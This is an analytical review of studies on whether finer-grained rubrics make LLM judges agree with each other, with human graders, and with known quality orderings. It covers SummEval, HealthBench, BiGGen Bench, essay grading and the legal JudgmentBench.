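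The experiment most relevant to rubrics used responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. Judges first wrote down relevant knowledge about the task and their own likely biases, then wrote a rubric and scored the responses. The researchers varied how much of the rubric the judges shared. The table gives the average correlation between judges.

| What the judges shared | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
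| Nothing; each wrote its own rubric | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Names of five dimensions, such as "style" and "structure" | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| A complete rubric that Claude wrote | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| A complete rubric, fixed in advance for all runs | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Sharing the names raised the average correlation across the two models from 0.24 to 0.62. The claim that rubric structure accounts for 62% of agreement comes from this increase of 0.38, which is about 62% of the final value. But correlations can't be divided into shares this way, and the figure covers responses from only two models.

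Judges without a shared rubric may correlate poorly because they are grading different things. If one grades the landlord email for tone and another for completeness, they can give different scores without either being wrong. One purpose of a shared rubric is to make them grade the same thing, so the low correlation without it doesn't prove that their agreement under it is illusory.

Judges agreed about as much when they shared only the names as when they shared the complete rubric. The table's second and third rows aren't directly comparable, because the second averages all three pairs of judges and the third covers only Gemini and GPT. For that pair, sharing the complete rubric instead of only the names changed the correlation from 0.59 to 0.61 on DeepSeek's responses and from 0.68 to 0.65 on Qwen's. This is evidence against a large benefit from sharing detailed criteria, but it doesn't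 compare coarse rubrics with fine ones, because the judges that shared only the names still wrote their own detailed criteria.

Song and colleagues also give an example in which judges agreed but their scores weren't valid. Gemini gave 9.9 and Claude gave 9.3 to a response that pitched a tutoring company in China to investors, because of its professional presentation. Neither score accounted for China's 2021 ban on this kind of business. When the judges had to recall relevant knowledge before scoring, Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT's was 3.7, while Gemini's stayed at 9.9. The judges agreed less after this step, but two of them had identified a serious flaw.

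Across all tasks, this method lowered the average correlation from 0.64 to 0.43 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.67 to 0.53 for Qwen3-235B. The researchers attribute the drop to the added knowledge, but the judges also no longer shared a rubric, which reduces agreement by itself. Without human scores, we can't tell which verdicts were more accurate.

### Removing the criteria but keeping the answer

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested rubrics more directly by changing the information given to the judges while keeping the questions, answers and judges the same. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and then graded all the answers.

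With the full rubric, the intraclass correlation was 0.92. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences in how strict the judges were explained 0.2%. The remaining 4.3% came from judges reacting differently to particular answers. More expensive judges gave almost the same scores. The judges also gave every blank answer sheet zero and gave the official answers 99% of full marks on average, so they weren't just agreeing on the wrong scores.

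The six judges were only two models at different settings, which makes the 0.2% less impressive. The figure also depends on the official answer, which Lin counts as part of the rubric. To find out which part of the rubric mattered, Lin had the judges regrade 12 of the questions with less guidance.

| What the judges saw besides the question and the response | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria with levels | 0.880 |
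| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria had no measurable effect on reliability as long as the judges had the official answer. Removing the official answer too made the scores less reliable and raised them by 7.4% of full marks. Similarly, in FLASK, removing the reference answer reduced GPT-4's agreement with people much more than removing the rubric text did.

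Without the criteria, the average gap between the highest and lowest score for the same answer grew from 12.2% to 14.5% of full marks, a small difference that the intraclass correlation doesn't show. With only 12 questions, each graded once per judge in this test, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The drop to 0.628 comes only partly from judges disagreeing more, because an intraclass correlation also falls when judges give different answers more similar scores. In an extreme case Lin found among six questions whose exam boards had published no rubric, the judges' average scores for different answers had a standard deviation of only 4.3% of full marks, compared with about 22% on questions with detailed rubrics. If judges' errors have a standard deviation of 5% in both cases, the intraclass correlation is about 0.95 with the wider spread and 0.43 with the narrower one. The reported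 values were close to these, at 0.953 and 0.466, and the judges' scores for the same answer were about equally far apart in both cases.

In the experiment with 12 questions, the spread between answers fell to a median of 68% of its original size when judges had neither the official answer nor the criteria. If the amount of error had stayed the same, this alone would have lowered the intraclass correlation from 0.88 to about 0.77. The rest of the drop probably comes from judges disagreeing more. The estimate of 0.77 is rough because the median covers only the five questions that clearly separated the answers. On a mathematics question, where judges could work out the answer themselves, the spread didn't shrink.

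Essays are the main exception to the finding about official answers. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, so the benefit of having one must come from the other nine. The six models' average scores on the essays differed by at most 4% of full marks at every level of guidance, even with a 26-level rubric. No human examiner had graded the essays, so Lin couldn't determine whether they were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

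## Do finer rubrics bring LLM judges closer to human graders?

LLM judges can agree closely with one another and still score responses differently from people, so their agreement with people has to be tested separately. Ideally, people would grade a set of responses once, a judge would grade the same responses under a coarse rubric and a fine one, and researchers would compare both sets of judge scores with the human scores. But people need a rubric too, and a judge has an advantage when it uses the same rubric they did.

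### Which rubric the people used

Kim and colleagues had two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Prometheus-2-BGB, score BiGGen Bench responses with three kinds of criteria: general ones from MT-Bench, skill-level ones from FLASK, and BiGGen Bench's own instance-specific rubrics. With both judges, the instance-specific rubrics gave the highest Pearson correlation with human scores. Skill-level criteria did worse than general ones, which contradicts FLASK's finding that skill-level scoring came slightly closer to human scores than a single overall score did.

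Kim and colleagues suggest that the contradiction comes from the order in which each team chose its tasks and criteria. FLASK's team chose 12 skills first and matched them to existing tasks, while BiGGen Bench's team wrote the tasks first and then criteria for each. FLASK's skills may well be a poor fit for BiGGen Bench's tasks. For example, none of the skills covers tool use. But the general criteria weren't written for these tasks either, so the explanation doesn't account for why they did better than the skills.

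A simpler explanation may be that a judge with instance-specific rubrics was answering the same question as the human graders. According to an appendix to *SPRI* (2025), a paper on aligning language models with written principles, people graded the BiGGen Bench responses with those same rubrics. In the task about Emma's castle of blocks, they scored how well the response predicted what Emma would say to her brother. A judge asked about readability could correctly give a clear but wrong prediction a 5, which would count as disagreement with the human graders. A general question about quality at least covers whether the prediction is right.

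FLASK had the opposite bias, because its labelers had scored by skill. In both benchmarks, the judge agreed most with human graders when it used the same rubric they had, so the contradiction may have little to do with granularity. To test this, Kim and colleagues would need human scores under all three kinds of criteria.

Prometheus-2-BGB also had the advantage of training on 50,490 of GPT-4's judgments of BiGGen Bench responses, presumably made with the instance-specific rubrics. Its scores with these rubrics correlated more strongly with human scores than those of the stronger GPT-4 Turbo did with general criteria, but the training could explain much of the difference.

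LLM judges and human graders still sometimes disagree when they use the same rubric. With the instance-specific rubrics, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human graders averaged 0.623, ranging from 0.478 on theory of mind to 0.718 on grounding. These values may be too high, because the crowd workers had to match GPT-4's scores to qualify.

### Telling a physician's answer from a bad one

Dhole and Agichtein compared four levels of detail on HealthBench conversations. Several Qwen models judged pairs of answers, each containing one by a physician and one "bad" answer. The judges gave a single overall score without a rubric, or checked criteria one at a time from one of three sets:

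- **Axes:** five broad qualities, such as accuracy and completeness, applied to every conversation.
- **Shared criteria:** 37 narrower criteria, each used for many conversations.
- **Query-specific criteria:** the ones physicians wrote for that conversation.

Judges picked the physician's answer most often with the query-specific criteria. They picked it less often with the shared criteria, but still more often than with no rubric. Judges often marked the coarser criteria as met for both answers, which produced many ties.

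Ties make accuracy hard to interpret. Suppose a judge prefers the physician's answer in 45% of pairs, prefers the bad answer in 15%, and scores the rest equally. Its accuracy is 45% if ties count as mistakes and 65% if each counts as half right. Some of the finer rubrics' advantage could therefore come from having more possible scores and so fewer ties.

The larger problem is that Dhole and Agichtein made the bad answers by giving a Qwen model the user's message with criteria from other, randomly chosen conversations, and telling it to follow those criteria. For the woman in labour at a rural health post, the model might have had to follow criteria about a child's fever or a drug's side effects. Such an answer would fail almost any criterion specific to her situation but might pass a broad one about communication. The test shows that query-specific criteria detect answers written to the wrong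 criteria, which is easier than choosing between two sensible answers to the same question.

It also doesn't measure human agreement directly, because nobody graded the pairs. The "correct" choice is the answer a physician wrote, and physicians' answers had low average scores even under the expert rubrics. A stronger test would use pairs of plausible answers and ask physicians which they prefer.

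### Splitting an essay grade into criteria

Huynh and colleagues tested splitting and editing rubrics on school essays that people had graded. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored responses to three assignments, one persuasive and two about a reading passage. The models gave either one overall score or separate scores for criteria such as organization and word choice. In an "edited" version, the judge graded each criterion in a separate call and was also given background information and three graded essays.

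The table shows Kendall's tau between LLM judges' scores and human scores. The last two columns show the average tau across individual criteria, comparing judge and human scores on the same criterion.

| Assignment | Judge | Overall score | Separate criteria | Separate criteria, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essay | GPT-4o | 0.437 | 0.449 | 0.535 |
| Persuasive essay | Llama | 0.576 | 0.539 | 0.520 |
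| First passage | GPT-4o | 0.695 | 0.658 | 0.675 |
| First passage | Llama | 0.700 | 0.671 | 0.668 |
| Second passage | GPT-4o | 0.629 | 0.575 | 0.620 |
| Second passage | Llama | 0.666 | 0.613 | 0.625 |

For GPT-4o, splitting helped only on the persuasive essay, where four of the five criteria had higher agreement than the overall score. Huynh and colleagues attribute this to the essay's complex overall rubric, which requires a grader to combine elaboration, organization, fluency and awareness of the audience. The overall rubrics for the reading passages are simpler, so splitting them saves the judge less work and may even add work.

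Llama's results don't support this explanation, though it is reasonable. Llama also used the complex rubric for the persuasive essay, and its overall score agreed with human graders more than any of its five separate scores did. The evidence that complexity has an effect therefore comes from one judge on one assignment. GPT-4o's overall agreement on that assignment was unusually low, so the model may simply have handled the long prompt badly.

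Adding examples and background raised GPT-4o's agreement on every criterion. For word choice in the persuasive essay, tau rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama gained little from these additions on the reading passages, and its agreement fell on most criteria for the persuasive essay. The benefit seems to depend on the judge as well as the examples.

### Comparing with the same human scores

The essay table doesn't show whether finer rubrics bring LLM judges closer to human graders, because its columns use different human scores. It compares a judge's organization score with human organization scores, and the judge's overall score with human overall scores. Organization could just be easier to judge consistently. The two sets of human scores also come from different datasets and graders, and agreed with each other only at 0.591 to 0.681.

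In their appendix, Huynh and colleagues combine each judge's separate scores and compare the result with people's overall scores. In this comparison, splitting the scoring lowers GPT-4o's agreement with people on all three assignments.

| Assignment | GPT-4o's overall score | Separate scores, combined | Separate scores, edited and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essay | 0.437 | 0.279 | 0.401 |
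| First passage | 0.695 | 0.669 | 0.682 |
| Second passage | 0.629 | 0.585 | 0.644 |

The persuasive essay, which earlier showed a small gain, now shows the largest loss. Llama's agreement on that essay also fell, from 0.576 to 0.467, but rose slightly on the first passage, from 0.700 to 0.710.

Some of the loss comes from how the researchers combined the scores. They ranked one essay above another only if it scored at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. This rule avoids inventing weights for the criteria, but it leaves many pairs without a winner. The judges' scores are probability-weighted averages, such as 3.72, so exact ties on a criterion are rare and the better essay must usually win on all of them. This is hardest on the persuasive essay, which has five criteria while the others have four. A simple average would have ranked nearly every pair and might have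 reduced the loss.

### Yes-or-no questions and overall scores

Huynh and colleagues also used 250 responses from InFoBench, which three experts had scored from 1 to 5 and graded with yes-or-no questions. GPT-4o's agreement with people was 0.536 for overall scores, 0.464 for questions asked in separate calls, and 0.167 for questions asked in a single call. The first figure uses people's overall scores and the other two use their yes-or-no answers, so the lower figures do not by themselves show that splitting the evaluation into questions is harmful.

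The next table includes the comparison with the same human scores. For its last two columns, the researchers converted the judges' answers into the share of requirements met.

| How the judge graded | GPT-4o and people's yes-or-no answers | GPT-4o and people's overall scores | Llama and people's overall scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | – | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Questions in separate calls | 0.464 | 0.474 | 0.421 |
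| Questions in one call | 0.167 | 0.340 | 0.183 |

Overall scoring still agrees better with human graders than separate questions do, but with GPT-4o the difference is only 0.062. Huynh and colleagues didn't report a significance test for this difference. When they added three examples to the overall rubric, agreement rose by 0.049 for GPT-4o and 0.108 for Llama. Neither gain was statistically significant, so a gap of 0.062 could easily be due to chance.

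The figure of 0.464 is also better than it looks. It appears to be based on individual answers, which are 0 or 1 for people but probabilities, such as 0.83, for the judge. Because people's answers tie far more often than the judge's, even a perfect judge can reach only √(2p(1 − p)) in the version of Kendall's tau that the researchers used, where p is the share of "yes" answers from people. The maximum is 0.71 if people say "yes" half the time and 0.57 if they say it 80% of the time.

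The same three experts answered the checklist questions and gave overall scores, yet the share of questions they answered "yes" agreed with their overall scores at only 0.534. A judge that reproduced all of their yes-or-no answers would therefore match their overall scores no better than GPT-4o did by giving an overall score directly. The checklist seems to lose information when its answers are combined into a score, and Huynh and colleagues suggest this happens because the questions are weighted equally.

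The single call failed more clearly, because both judges became much more likely to answer "yes" when they saw all the questions together, an example of rubric interference. On the essays, a single call did less harm. For both reading passages, it even raised GPT-4o's agreement on the first criterion listed, but agreement on the third, language, fell. An evaluator who tests a fine-grained rubric only in a single call may therefore blame the rubric for a problem caused by the procedure.

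Some of the disagreement between LLM judges and people reflects disagreement among people. GPT-4o's overall scores had a tau of 0.792 with human scores when all three experts agreed, 0.559 when two did, and 0.220 when none did. Huynh and colleagues conclude that an evaluator should first get people to agree. But experts probably agree most on very good and very bad responses, which are also easier for a judge to rank. Getting people to agree more might therefore raise the judge's agreement with them by less than these figures suggest.

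### How much description a judge needs

A rubric can list separate criteria without describing them in detail. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz et al., 2025) varied how much detail the prompt gave about each criterion and compared the judges with the same human scores each time. Its eight datasets cover summaries, conversations, stories and reasoning, with 34 criteria in total. A generic prompt asked judges to rate quality from 1 to 5, a second added only the criterion's name, and a third added a definition and a description of each score. The judges had no reference answers.

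| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion's name | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Telling GPT-4 Turbo which quality to score raised its Pearson correlation with human scores by 0.054, but adding the full description raised it by only another 0.001. The first gain is partly due to the generic prompt not naming the quality people had scored. The second comparison is fairer because both prompts named it.

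Descriptions helped the two smallest models more, raising their correlations by 0.05 to 0.06. They also helped with less familiar criteria. In one dataset of stories, the average correlation across judges rose from 0.273 with only the criteria's names to 0.340 with full rubrics. On FLASK's data, it barely changed (0.409 and 0.408). A judge can probably score "fluency" or "factuality" from the name alone, but needs a description to score surprise in a story the way a particular group of researchers meant it.

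Murugadoss and colleagues also tried perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, which requires no grading prompt. On FLASK's data, its average correlation with human scores was 0.448, higher than that of any of the three prompts. The averages may not cover the same models, since the researchers couldn't compute perplexity for the GPT models. Even so, a moderate correlation with human scores doesn't prove that a judge has applied the criteria, because it may partly arise from people and judges both giving higher scores to fluent, conventional text.

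These models date from 2023 and 2024, and stronger judges may need descriptions of familiar qualities even less. Instance-specific criteria would still be necessary, because no judge can infer from the word "completeness" that a lawyer considers a particular clause of a contract essential.

### Clarifying the criteria that judges dispute

If judges disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear, and an evaluator could try to fix the wording without collecting human scores. Han and Kim (2026) tested this idea in *Agreement Without Alignment* with 129,770 requests to five judges: three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used news summaries from SummEval, health conversations from HealthBench, and chatbot dialogues from USR. The original rubrics were the guidelines human annotators had followed.

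Claude Opus 5.5 first split the summary and dialogue guidelines into smaller criteria, while the 34 shared HealthBench criteria stayed the same. The five judges then applied all the criteria to a development set. For each quality, such as coherence, the program selected the criteria on which the judges disagreed most, up to half of them and no more than five. Claude rewrote each selected criterion using the disputed cases and the judges' reasons. Where possible, it also added examples that all five judges had passed or all five had failed.

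Any rewriting might improve agreement, so as a control, Han and Kim had Claude rewrite an equal number of other criteria in the same way. They also tested the list of smaller criteria without any rewriting.

| Dataset | Rubric | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
| SummEval | Listed criteria | 0.556 | 0.480 |
| SummEval | Disputed criteria clarified | 0.646 | 0.494 |
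| SummEval | Other criteria clarified | 0.572 | 0.516 |
| HealthBench | Original | 0.375 | 0.681 |
| HealthBench | Listed criteria | 0.358 | 0.681 |
| HealthBench | Disputed criteria clarified | 0.362 | 0.659 |
| HealthBench | Other criteria clarified | 0.359 | 0.665 |
| USR | Original | 0.659 | 0.730 |
| USR | Listed criteria | 0.663 | 0.730 |
| USR | Disputed criteria clarified | 0.685 | 0.735 |
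| USR | Other criteria clarified | 0.678 | 0.748 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges. The metric for agreement with people is Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's correlation for USR, so agreement with people can't be compared across datasets.

On SummEval, clarifying the disputed criteria raised alpha by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092), while clarifying other criteria had almost no effect. But agreement with the experts changed by only −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). A small change is still possible, but a gain of more than about 0.02 is unlikely.

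Listing smaller criteria slightly lowered agreement among judges on SummEval and HealthBench and left it about the same on USR. This is only a limited test of splitting criteria, because judges still gave one score for each quality instead of judging each listed item.

On HealthBench, the procedure changed only five of the 34 criteria, and those five applied to 15% of the test cases, so a large effect on the total was unlikely. The small rise in alpha on USR didn't meet the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after clarifying the disputed criteria than after clarifying other ones, though each difference could be zero.

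Han and Kim explain that the editing model didn't know how people had understood a disputed criterion. Suppose judges disagree about whether a brief email to a landlord is polite, and the editor adds that a polite email must include a greeting and thanks. The judges may now agree that the email fails, but if the human graders thought it was polite, the clearer criterion has made the judges agree on the wrong answer.

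An important limit of this result is that the human graders never saw the clarified rubrics. They scored with the original guidelines, so the experiment shows that clarifying a rubric for judges alone may not help. People who graded with the clarified version might have agreed more with the judges and with each other. Three of the five judges were also Claude models, and another Claude model edited the rubrics, which may have favoured wording that those judges interpreted the same way.

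LLM judges can agree on a mistake, and an agreement statistic would count that as a success. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response doesn't ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim tested it with a response that consisted entirely of such questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that the response should fail but then marked the criterion as met, and GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met.

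### How judges can share a standard that people don't

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) examined this kind of agreement on questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages. Three people and five LLM judges scored 1,182 answers on two subjective criteria (linguistic acceptability and hallucinations) and on task quality, which concerns requirements a grader can check. The table gives the average Pearson correlation between pairs of graders.

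| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person | Estimated overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 34% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 45% |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 70% |

On the subjective criteria, LLM judges agreed with each other about as much as people agreed with each other, but the judges agreed with people much less. If the judges and people were measuring the same quality with similar amounts of random error, all three correlations would be about equal.

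The last column comes from a simple model. Suppose a judge's scores have three independent parts: a quality that people also score, a taste that only the judges share, and random error. Two judges agree because of both the quality and the shared taste, while a judge and a person agree only because of the quality. The quality then accounts for the following share of what the judges have in common:

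overlap = (judge–person correlation)² / (judge–judge correlation × person–person correlation)

For linguistic acceptability, this is 0.207² / (0.356 × 0.357), or about 0.34. Roughly a third of what the judges share is also shared by people, and the rest is something people don't use, perhaps a preference for formal language. The estimate assumes that graders' errors are independent.

The same model can explain the SummEval result. For linguistic acceptability, the quality accounts for 0.12 of the variation in a judge's scores, the shared taste for 0.24, and random error for 0.64. If a clearer rubric moved 0.07 from random error to the shared taste, the correlation between judges would rise from 0.36 to 0.43, but their correlation with human scores would stay at 0.207. If the 0.07 went to the quality instead, both correlations would rise.

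Mukherjee and colleagues describe these differences as angles. They subtract each grader's average from that grader's scores and treat the results as a vector with one entry per answer. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is the Pearson correlation, so perfectly correlated scores are 0° apart and uncorrelated scores are 90° apart. The direction that best captures what the judges had in common was 64° to 66° from people's scores on the subjective criteria (a correlation of about 0.42) and 48° from them on task quality (about 0.67).

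Averaging more judges reduces random error but doesn't remove the preferences they share. On linguistic acceptability, a single judge's correlation with the average of two people was about 0.25. The average of five judges reached 0.38, and a third person reached 0.43. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise that no panel would match the person, as they estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40. But five judges closed roughly 70% of the gap between one judge and the person. On task quality, the panel of five did better than one person (0.63 compared with 0.55). Comparing a panel with a single person favours the panel, however, since averaging several people would also reduce their errors.

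The contrast between subjective and checkable criteria suggests that finer rubrics could help when they make criteria more checkable. Replacing "Is this email good?" with "Does it give 3 March?" leaves less room for the judges' shared taste, but replacing it with "Is it polite?" may not. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't compare coarse and fine versions of the same rubric, though, and tested only one checkable criterion. The results also varied by language. The judges' average correlation with each other exceeded their correlation with people by 0.227 in Bengali but only 0.005 in Telugu.

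On a separate health benchmark, the researchers trained judges on human scores to bring them closer to people. Training made the judges use a wider range of scores but hardly changed the angle between their scores and people's. The best result, a correlation of 0.184 with human scores, came from a trained model with 24 billion parameters that was also given examples of answers people had rated. GPT-5.5 without such examples reached 0.123. Both correlations are low, but the researchers couldn't compare them with how well people agree with each other, because the dataset doesn't identify which person gave each score.

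## Do finer rubrics rank models and responses correctly?

A rubric used to choose between two models should give the better model the higher score. Agreement between graders can't show that it does, because the rubric defines what counts as good. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for auditing rubrics, likewise starts from the idea that changing the rubric changes what a given judge measures. Testing a ranking therefore requires a standard of quality from outside the rubric.

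### Three outside standards

Known correct answers are the most reliable standard, but many tasks have none. A researcher could check whether a rubric favours legal briefs that won their cases, but weak briefs also win when the law is on their side. Skill at questions with correct answers may also not carry over to open-ended tasks. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical model, compares ten models in their reasoning modes. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on difficult exam questions (71.3%) and the worst on HealthBench Hard (23.1%), a set of 1,000 difficult HealthBench conversations. This difference doesn't show that either ranking is wrong, since advising a patient takes more than knowing the answer.

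Expert preference is available for any task, but experts disagree. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes a German mock exam in which 15 or 16 people graded each of 15 scripts with the model solution in front of them. The highest and lowest grades for a script differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Averaging several experts' grades makes them much more reliable. Among 17 US law professors in 1968, reliability was 0.58 for one professor's grades and 0.96 for the average of all 17. But averaging doesn't remove preferences that the experts share, such as a liking for long answers.

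Researchers can also deliberately produce better and worse versions of an answer, so they know the intended order. The versions may still differ in ways the researchers didn't intend.

### JudgmentBench: scoring answers and comparing them

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses built-in differences to compare rubric scoring with pairwise comparison, in which a grader only picks the better of two answers. Its 30 tasks come from a private collection owned by Harvey, a legal AI company. One task is to find the provisions in a services contract that a change of control would trigger. Lawyers wrote a rubric for each task, with 13 criteria on average, and other lawyers reviewed it. The rubrics also subtract points for fabrications and irrelevant material.

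Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers at three levels, with its prompt setting all six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance) to "excellent", "good" or "intermediate". In a check, GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs, and the good one to the intermediate one in 67. Other ways of varying quality produced preference rates of up to 90%, but the researchers wanted difficult comparisons.

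The graders were 51 practising lawyers with a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgments.

| Measure | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
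| Single comparisons favouring the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

In the second row, a tie between two rubric scores counts as half. The 95% confidence intervals for both differences in accuracy exclude zero, at 0.494 to 1.021 for the correlation and 6.7 to 18.6 points for the single comparisons.

The correlations make the gap look larger than it is for any one decision, because the researchers pooled about 17 judgments of each pair of levels before ranking them. If each of 17 independent judgments has a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, the majority will favour it about 93% of the time. If the chance is 54.2%, the majority will favour it only about 64% of the time. The researchers averaged rubric scores instead of taking votes, so the 64% figure is only a rough guide, but the calculation shows how pooling can turn a modest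 advantage into a large one. The correlation is the relevant figure for a benchmark with many graders, while the 12.7-point difference in single comparisons is the relevant one for a lawyer choosing between two drafts.

JudgmentBench doesn't test whether fine rubrics work better than coarse ones, because no lawyer gave an answer a single overall score. Comparing answers may be easier than scoring them, whatever the rubric. On RubricBench, judges picked the response that humans preferred far more often with human-written rubrics than with no rubric. Those judges were choosing between two responses, so a detailed rubric may help more when the grader can also compare.

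### How far the lawyers agreed

The lawyers' rubric scores had a reliability of 0.442 across the 206 cases where several lawyers scored the same answer. Only three pairwise comparisons were judged by more than one lawyer, because each lawyer usually saw different versions of the answers. Yang, Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether lawyers preferred the same quality level as most of the other lawyers on that task, and found that they did 66.2% of the time. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.442 because it doesn't correct for chance or hold the answers constant.

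Any two lawyers preferred the same level only 55.3% of the time. This is close to the 55.7% expected if each lawyer independently favoured the higher level 66.9% of the time (0.669² + 0.331²). The lawyers therefore seem to have shared little beyond a mild preference for the higher level, but pooling their judgments was enough to recover the intended order.

### The same test with LLM judges

Eight LLM judges repeated the task, and all of them matched the intended order more often when comparing answers than when scoring them. For five of these judges, the table gives the share of single comparisons that favoured the higher level.

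| Grader | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.2% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.0% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.4's rubric scores tended to reverse the intended order because of the penalties, with a mean rank correlation of −0.250. Intermediate, good and excellent answers earned 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points on average but lost 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 to penalties, leaving 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the penalties, the excellent answers had a higher average score than the intermediate ones on 83% of tasks, up from 37%. Removing the penalties changed the lawyers' results very little.

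GPT-5.4 may have graded too harshly, or its scores may have been correct. An answer with more content has more room for fabricated or irrelevant material, which a lawyer would want a grader to notice. If the scores were correct, the intended order was wrong.

### Length and the intended order

The excellent answers were typically about twice as long as the intermediate ones. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, a higher rate than any judge in the table achieved.

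To measure the effect, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude wrote a new version of the weaker one. The old version had been shorter than the excellent answer, and the new one was longer by about the same amount. The lawyers preferred the excellent answer in 43.7% of comparisons, down from 70.3%.

Yang, Chen and colleagues interpret this with a simple model. Suppose length adds L to the excellent answer's win rate when that answer is longer and subtracts L when it is shorter, while its other qualities add Q both times:

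before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

Solving these gives 13.3 points for L and 7.0 for Q. About two-thirds of the original preference was therefore associated with length, and the excellent answer would win 57% of comparisons if length were balanced. The share that remains after accounting for length is imprecisely estimated, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 57%. The longer rewrites may also have contained better analysis, so the preference for them isn't necessarily a bias.

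The preferences of experienced lawyers also give a reason to doubt the intended order. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice preferred the higher-level answer 74% of the time, but those with at least 20 years did so only 56% of the time. If the excellent answers were clearly better, the most experienced lawyers should have preferred them at least as often. That group had only seven lawyers, though, so the difference could be due to chance.

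### Were the rubrics or the answers at fault?

GPT-5.4 still did better by comparing answers (58%) than by scoring them (45%) when the researchers set each answer's six qualities to different levels. These mixed answers tested whether a rubric handles trade-offs better than an overall impression, such as when one brief is thorough but unclear and another is sharp but incomplete. The test matters because real answers rarely differ in six qualities at once. No lawyers judged the mixed answers.

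Another objection is that better rubrics might have recovered the order, since the researchers used the ones they tested as supplied, without first validating them on graded answers. The rubrics were at least aimed at the right qualities. Harvey explained the purpose of each of the 84 criteria in five of them, and 80% matched one of the six qualities in the prompt.

Most of the matches were to completeness, however. It is much easier to write a criterion for whether a legal memo mentions a clause than for whether its argument would persuade a judge. If an answer is better in a way that no criterion covers, its rubric score won't reflect that. Nagl points out a related risk in law exams. German law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong because it differs from the model solution, but no study in that review tests whether automatic graders accept such alternatives.

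A rubric can also have the opposite flaw and require something the user never asked for. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, by Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), includes criteria for naming the guideline behind a conclusion, although the prompts ask only for an interpretation of the case. Ten models averaged 0.165 on these criteria and 0.366 on the criteria for applying the evidence. A model that reaches the right conclusion can therefore score lower than one that cites more sources. The researchers defend the criteria because a citation lets a clinician check the advice.

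### Criteria that don't separate the answers

Most of the legal criteria did not distinguish between the quality levels. Yang, Chen and colleagues compared the points lawyers gave on the same criterion to answers from different levels, leaving out the penalties. Excellent and intermediate answers tied in 75.4% of comparisons. The excellent answer got more points in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%.

That is an average lead of 0.036 per criterion, or about half a criterion on a rubric of 13. If criteria have equal weight and their results are independent, the lead has a standard deviation of about 1.8 criteria across pairs. The excellent answer would then score higher only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 75% would take about 90 criteria of the same kind.

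Two answers can tie on a criterion because both meet it or because both fail it. Total scores in JudgmentBench weren't bunched near the maximum, so a general ceiling effect doesn't explain the ties there. There is a ceiling effect on the guideline questions in the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, where the ten models answered between 311 and 318 of 319 correctly, leaving very small differences by which to rank them.

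### Longer answers meet more criteria

Most criteria test whether a response contains something, so a longer response has more chances to meet them. If each paragraph has an independent 10% chance of covering a given point, five paragraphs cover it 41% of the time and ten cover it 65% of the time. The longer response may be more useful, but an ordinary checklist doesn't deduct points for the extra time it takes to read.

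*KMed-31B Technical Report* gives HealthBench scores for four models, with and without a correction for length. The correction comes from HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark of clinicians' requests. All four models answered without extended reasoning.

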